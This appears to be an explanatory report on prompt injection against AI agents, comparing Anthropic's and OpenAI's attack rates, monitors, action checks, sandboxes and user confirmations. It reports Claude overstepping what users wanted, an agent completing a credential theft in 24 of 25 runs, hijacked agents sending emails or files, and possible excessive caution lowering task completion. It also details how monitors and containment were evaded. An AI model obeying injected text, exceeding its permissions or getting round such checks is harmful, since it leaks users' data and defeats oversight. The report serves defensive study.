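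Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test, since no real attacker could practise so long on the exact situation. That is a reasonable objection to using 90.93% as an estimate of everyday risk, but it doesn't justify using 2.68% instead, because the earlier Shade had also practised on the same scenarios.

Anthropic published no computer-use results for a similarly strengthened attacker. The very low computer-use rates, including the 0.07% for Fable 5.1, all come from the older kind of attack. They may hold up better than the coding rates did, but the card has no data on this. An agent that operates a whole computer usually also has a command line, so weaknesses found in coding tests could affect it directly.

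The browser test became less rigorous between July and September. In July, Anthropic presented it as an adaptive evaluation. By September, Anthropic was testing newer models with attacks that red-teamers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Some still worked on the bare models, but nobody had revised them to get past auto mode, which had attack rates of zero. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in other people's evaluations.

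#### When an older model answers

In the September tests, as on Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic's classifiers passed some requests to an older model, which changed the results considerably. In coding, the earlier Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in July. The September rate was 2.68%, and the older model, Opus 4.8, answered 57% of the requests.

In the browser test, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. An older model had taken over in 21 of those 29, although it took over in only about 16% of all attempts. By these figures, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after a fallback and about 0.9% of the time without one. The fallback, a safeguard against a different danger, had made prompt injection more likely to succeed. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

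The coding results look even better for Fable 5.1. It directly answered 2,826 requests from the stronger Shade, and no attack succeeded in any of them. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that fallback explains nearly all of Fable 5.1's attack rate. That is correct as a count, but the classifier sent Opus 4.8 the requests that looked like hacking, which probably included the most effective attacks on a coding agent. The requests left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist.

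### Anthropic as tester and seller

Anthropic sells the models and also designs the browser test, chooses the scenarios and decides which results to publish. A developer in this position could make a model look safer without stating anything false, for example by dropping scenarios that the model fails.

Anthropic's disclosures give some reason to trust its reporting. It published the 90.93% attack rate for Opus 5 and the 29.7% rate for Mythos 5, admitted the mistake about thinking, and announced that the stronger Shade would become its main coding test, which will make its future numbers worse. In earlier cards, it also reported on a live bug bounty in which outsiders attacked its latest model for rewards. Anthropic was still preparing the bounty for Opus 5 when the July card appeared.

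Outside tests broadly agree with Anthropic's where they overlap. In Anthropic's July browser test, attackers succeeded in 7% of scenarios against Sonnet 5 without safeguards. *BrowseSafe++* found a similar rate against the same model, 7.9% of tasks, when its adaptive attacker had to change something in an application. The rate was much higher when changing the agent's answer could count as success, so in this comparison the definition of success affected the results more than who ran the test.

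Anthropic's injection tables also omit the share of users' own tasks that the agents completed, which RedTeamCUA showed to be important. Incompetence is unlikely to explain the low attack rates, since these models do well on other tests, but excessive caution is harder to rule out, particularly with auto mode on. Anthropic says it checked every successful browser attack on its September list by hand and found them all to be low severity, but outsiders can't verify this from the card.

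### Opus 5.5 and pasted text

Anthropic released several more models in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which is meant for quick, repetitive work. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, and its system card again has a section on prompt injection. The review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers that section.

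In its 22 September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also calls the model more resistant than Opus 5. But in the card's summary, Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies these as instructions in text that the user pastes into her own message. Anthropic describes the change as a step backwards from both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Digital Matters looked for a figure for the size of the change and found none.

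If the employee asks an agent to open the room's page on the booking site and summarise it, the stranger's sentence about coffee reaches the model in a tool result. Opus 5.5 should ignore it at least as reliably as Opus 5 did. If she instead pastes the description into the chat and asks for a summary, the sentence arrives as part of her message. Opus 5.5 is then more likely than Opus 5 to treat it as her request, and may order the coffee if it has access to the canteen's ordering system.

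Digital Matters suggests that this case is harder because pasted text is unlabelled and appears where the model expects the user's own instructions. Text from a tool is labelled as someone else's, and a model can learn to distrust anything with that label. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists the behaviour among the problems they may notice and advises them to mark pasted text in users' messages. That helps when a developer's program can tell which words the user pasted. In an ordinary chat window, users would have to mark the pasted text themselves.

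The two statements in the summary are consistent because Anthropic had narrowed its definition of prompt injection. In October 2024, it used the term for feeding a model malicious instructions by any route. By July 2026, it defined the term in its cards as a malicious instruction hidden in the results of an agent's tools, and it tested only for that. A stranger's words in a user's own message fall outside this definition, so they would not have raised any of the attack rates in Anthropic's tables.

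## Safeguards built around the model

No model resists every injection, so developers surround their agents with other protections. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an agent into the chance that something goes wrong and the damage that follows. Training and detectors reduce the chance, while isolated machines and limits on files and networks reduce the damage. Anthropic has found that the chance is falling while the potential damage grows. Its staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access the company would have refused a year earlier.

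### A hostile email meets Anthropic's defenses

In Anthropic's example, an email hides instructions to forward confidential messages while Claude drafts replies to meeting requests. The user could be working with Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome) in the browser where she is logged in to her email.

Anthropic's defense begins in training, where it puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company keeps a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use, and adds any new attack that succeeds against a current model. If the training works, Claude will ignore instructions injected into an email and still draft the replies it was asked to write.

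When Claude calls a tool to open an email, a probe scans the result before Claude receives it. If the probe detects a likely injection, it adds a warning to distrust the content and keep to what the user asked for. Claude still receives the email, so it can answer a genuine message after a false alarm, but it could also follow a real injection if it doesn't heed the warning.

Suppose Claude falls for the trick and tries to forward the user's messages to a stranger. A classifier checks the action against her request before it runs. She asked for drafts, so the action should fail the check. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks her what to do. If the classifier keeps blocking its actions, Claude goes back to asking her to approve each step.

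Auto mode is Anthropic's name for the combination of the probes and the action check. Anthropic built it first for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and later added it to the browser extension.

### How the action check decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to decide whether to approve Claude's actions. The model doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's project, which are easy to review afterwards. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model receives only the user's messages and the actions Claude has requested. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the pages and files Claude has read, where an attacker's text would be.

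The check has two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic instructs to block when in doubt, makes a yes-or-no decision. If it decides to block, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning in writing. Anthropic measured the effect of the second stage:

| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (sample of 10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
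| Real cases of Claude overstepping missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable but roughly triples the share of dangerous actions it misses. With 0.4% of harmless actions wrongly blocked, a run of 100 would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors were independent. A wrong block usually leads only to a retry.

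The 17% comes from cases with no attacker, where Claude went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The artificial data thefts are closer to what the hostile email is meant to cause.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check using artificial attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

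### When layers fail together

In its July system card, Anthropic wrote that an attack has to defeat the probe and the action check independently. How much protection that gives depends on whether the two miss the same attacks:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{probe misses})\times P(\text{check misses}\mid\text{probe misses})$$

Suppose the probe misses 20% of attacks and the check misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of attacks get past both. If the probe also misses every attack that the check misses, 10% get past both, the same as with the check alone.

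In Claude Code, the probe and the action check probably fail for different reasons, because the probe evaluates the attacker's text and the action check never receives it. The two are less separate in the browser, where, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the action check can use the latest screenshot. It probably needs the screenshot to interpret a click at given coordinates, but the screenshot may include the attacker's text.

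Training and probes are less independent of each other. Anthropic uses the same library of attacks to improve both, so a new kind of attack may defeat both at once. A probe's warning also helps only if the model acts on it. This may be why probes made so little difference to the computer-use rates in Anthropic's system cards.

Defenses that rely on a model's judgment can all fail together when the harmful instructions come from the user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's detectors are designed to catch departures from what the user wants, and this request appeared to be what the user wanted. The company concluded that only limits on file and network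 access could have stopped the theft.

### Containment

Containment limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. In October 2024, Anthropic recommended isolated machines and lists of approved sites but left developers to set them up. It now builds such limits into its own products.

In the ordinary chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's computer. Claude Code works on the programmer's machine, where it can run in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. Inside the sandbox, it can read files but can change only those in the project, and it has no network access by default.

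Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge technical commands, so its limits don't depend on their approval. It runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folder the user has chosen. The user can make the folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions, and the user's stored passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

If the hostile email contained instructions to steal files from her laptop, this virtual machine would keep most of her files out of reach even if Claude obeyed. It can't protect messages in an online account where the agent is already logged in. For those, the closest equivalent is not to give the agent the login. Anthropic's Cowork has a built-in browser that is separate from the user's own and has none of her logins unless she imports them or signs in there.

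#### Failures that changed the design

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of similar flaws in Claude Code. The program processed some of a project's contents before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a hostile project could run code before the user answered. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the answer first.

Another report described a gap in Cowork's network filter, which allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to send the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the filter checked only where the data was going. It now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

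Anthropic originally ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The company therefore moved the agent loop outside. The code that Claude runs stays in the virtual machine, where the file and network limits still apply to it.

Anthropic noticed that established components, such as the virtual machine software, had held up in all its products, and that the flaws were in the parts it had written itself.

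### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's December 2025 account of protecting Atlas focuses on finding attacks before outsiders do. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser's agent, rewarding it for getting the agent to do what an attacker might want, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. OpenAI considers reinforcement learning well suited to these goals because they can take many steps, with no sign of success until the end.

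A reward at the end reveals little about why an attack failed, so OpenAI also let the attacker test draft injections in a simulator before choosing one. The simulator predicted how the agent would respond and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could then revise the draft and try again several times. Outsiders lack this advantage because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

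The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The unwanted resignation letter was one of its successes. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in external reports.

OpenAI then trained the agent against these attacks, prioritizing those it was failing to resist, and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. Because the attacker is one of OpenAI's most advanced models, it should become more skilled as those models improve.

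OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. The company expects attackers to adapt and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker that trains alongside a varied group of defending models, so each side has to keep improving against the other. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, however, Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5. Training against an automated attacker may therefore improve defenses against some kinds of attack much more than others.

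### Limiting what an agent can leak

OpenAI has also planned for attacks that succeed. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists play on people. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss these attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing.

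OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so a sensible company caps refunds in its software instead of relying only on the worker's judgment.

Most attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to send private information from a conversation to a third party. A web address can carry this information because whoever runs the site can read the full address requested. An agent could therefore leak a secret just by loading an image whose address contains it.

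According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the company lets an agent load an address automatically only if an independent index of the web already contains that exact address. The program that builds the index has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found on a public page is unlikely to contain a particular user's secret. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning.

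OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites but rejected the idea, partly because strict lists cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them. The rule it chose prevents only leaks through the address itself. A page that satisfies the rule may still contain lies or injected instructions.

### Asking the user

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask users to approve some actions. OpenAI's Atlas asks before consequential ones, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas also has a Watch Mode, meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a mode in which Claude asks before every action. The guide also lists some actions, such as permanently deleting files or messages, that need the user's permission in any mode.

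A confirmation request works best when the user can see at once that the action is wrong. Hardly anyone who read a request to send a resignation letter would approve it by mistake. A request to send a report is harder to judge if the user did want the report sent, but to someone else. A request doesn't help if the user approves it without reading it. RedTeamCUA found that attacks succeeded four times as often when everything Operator asked was approved.

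Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a study of 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

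Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but Willison pointed out that it still let 11% through. Adding human approval would have helped little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people may be more careful with their own files. Programmers' commands are harder to judge than a purchase or an email. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing auto mode as the new default. But refusals fell over long sessions, as they would if people were approving out of habit.

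People are more likely to object when a request seems worth reading. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, but they have evidently looked at it. This is a reason to ask users less often and show them what is at stake. For example, when OpenAI's software detects that an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it may show the user that information and ask for confirmation.

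### What each protection costs

| Protection | What it mainly reduces | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chance of a hijack | The agent may ignore instructions it needs |
| Probes | Chance of a hijack | Delay, and needless caution after false alarms |
| Action check | Chance that a hijack leads to harm | Some harmless actions blocked |
| User confirmation | Chance that a hijack leads to harm | Interruptions, and no unattended work |
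| Virtual machine and file limits | Damage | No access to files elsewhere on the computer |
| Network limits | Damage | No access to sites and services that nobody has approved |
| Working without logins | Damage | No tasks that need the user's accounts |
| OpenAI's rule for links | Damage | Warnings or detours for addresses missing from the public index |

Training, probes, action checks and confirmations can each fail on any given attempt, so a persistent attacker may eventually get through. A limit on file access doesn't weaken with repeated attempts, because the agent can't reach files outside the virtual machine. But a limit protects only what it covers, and a gap like the one in Cowork's network filter remains open until someone finds it.

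Strict limits can remove the features that make an agent useful. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT to saved copies of web pages and turns off file downloads and Agent Mode, which leaves no browser agent to hijack. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most people and designed it for those at higher risk, such as executives at prominent organisations.

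The virtual machine that isolates Claude Cowork also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of what happened, but acknowledges that these records don't replace live monitoring.

Containment can also make an agent more convenient. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because an agent that can reach little of value needs less supervision. Anthropic has also used auto mode to reduce these requests, and in October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. That should make people safer if they had been approving everything by habit. Anthropic has conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each request carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to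 important systems themselves.
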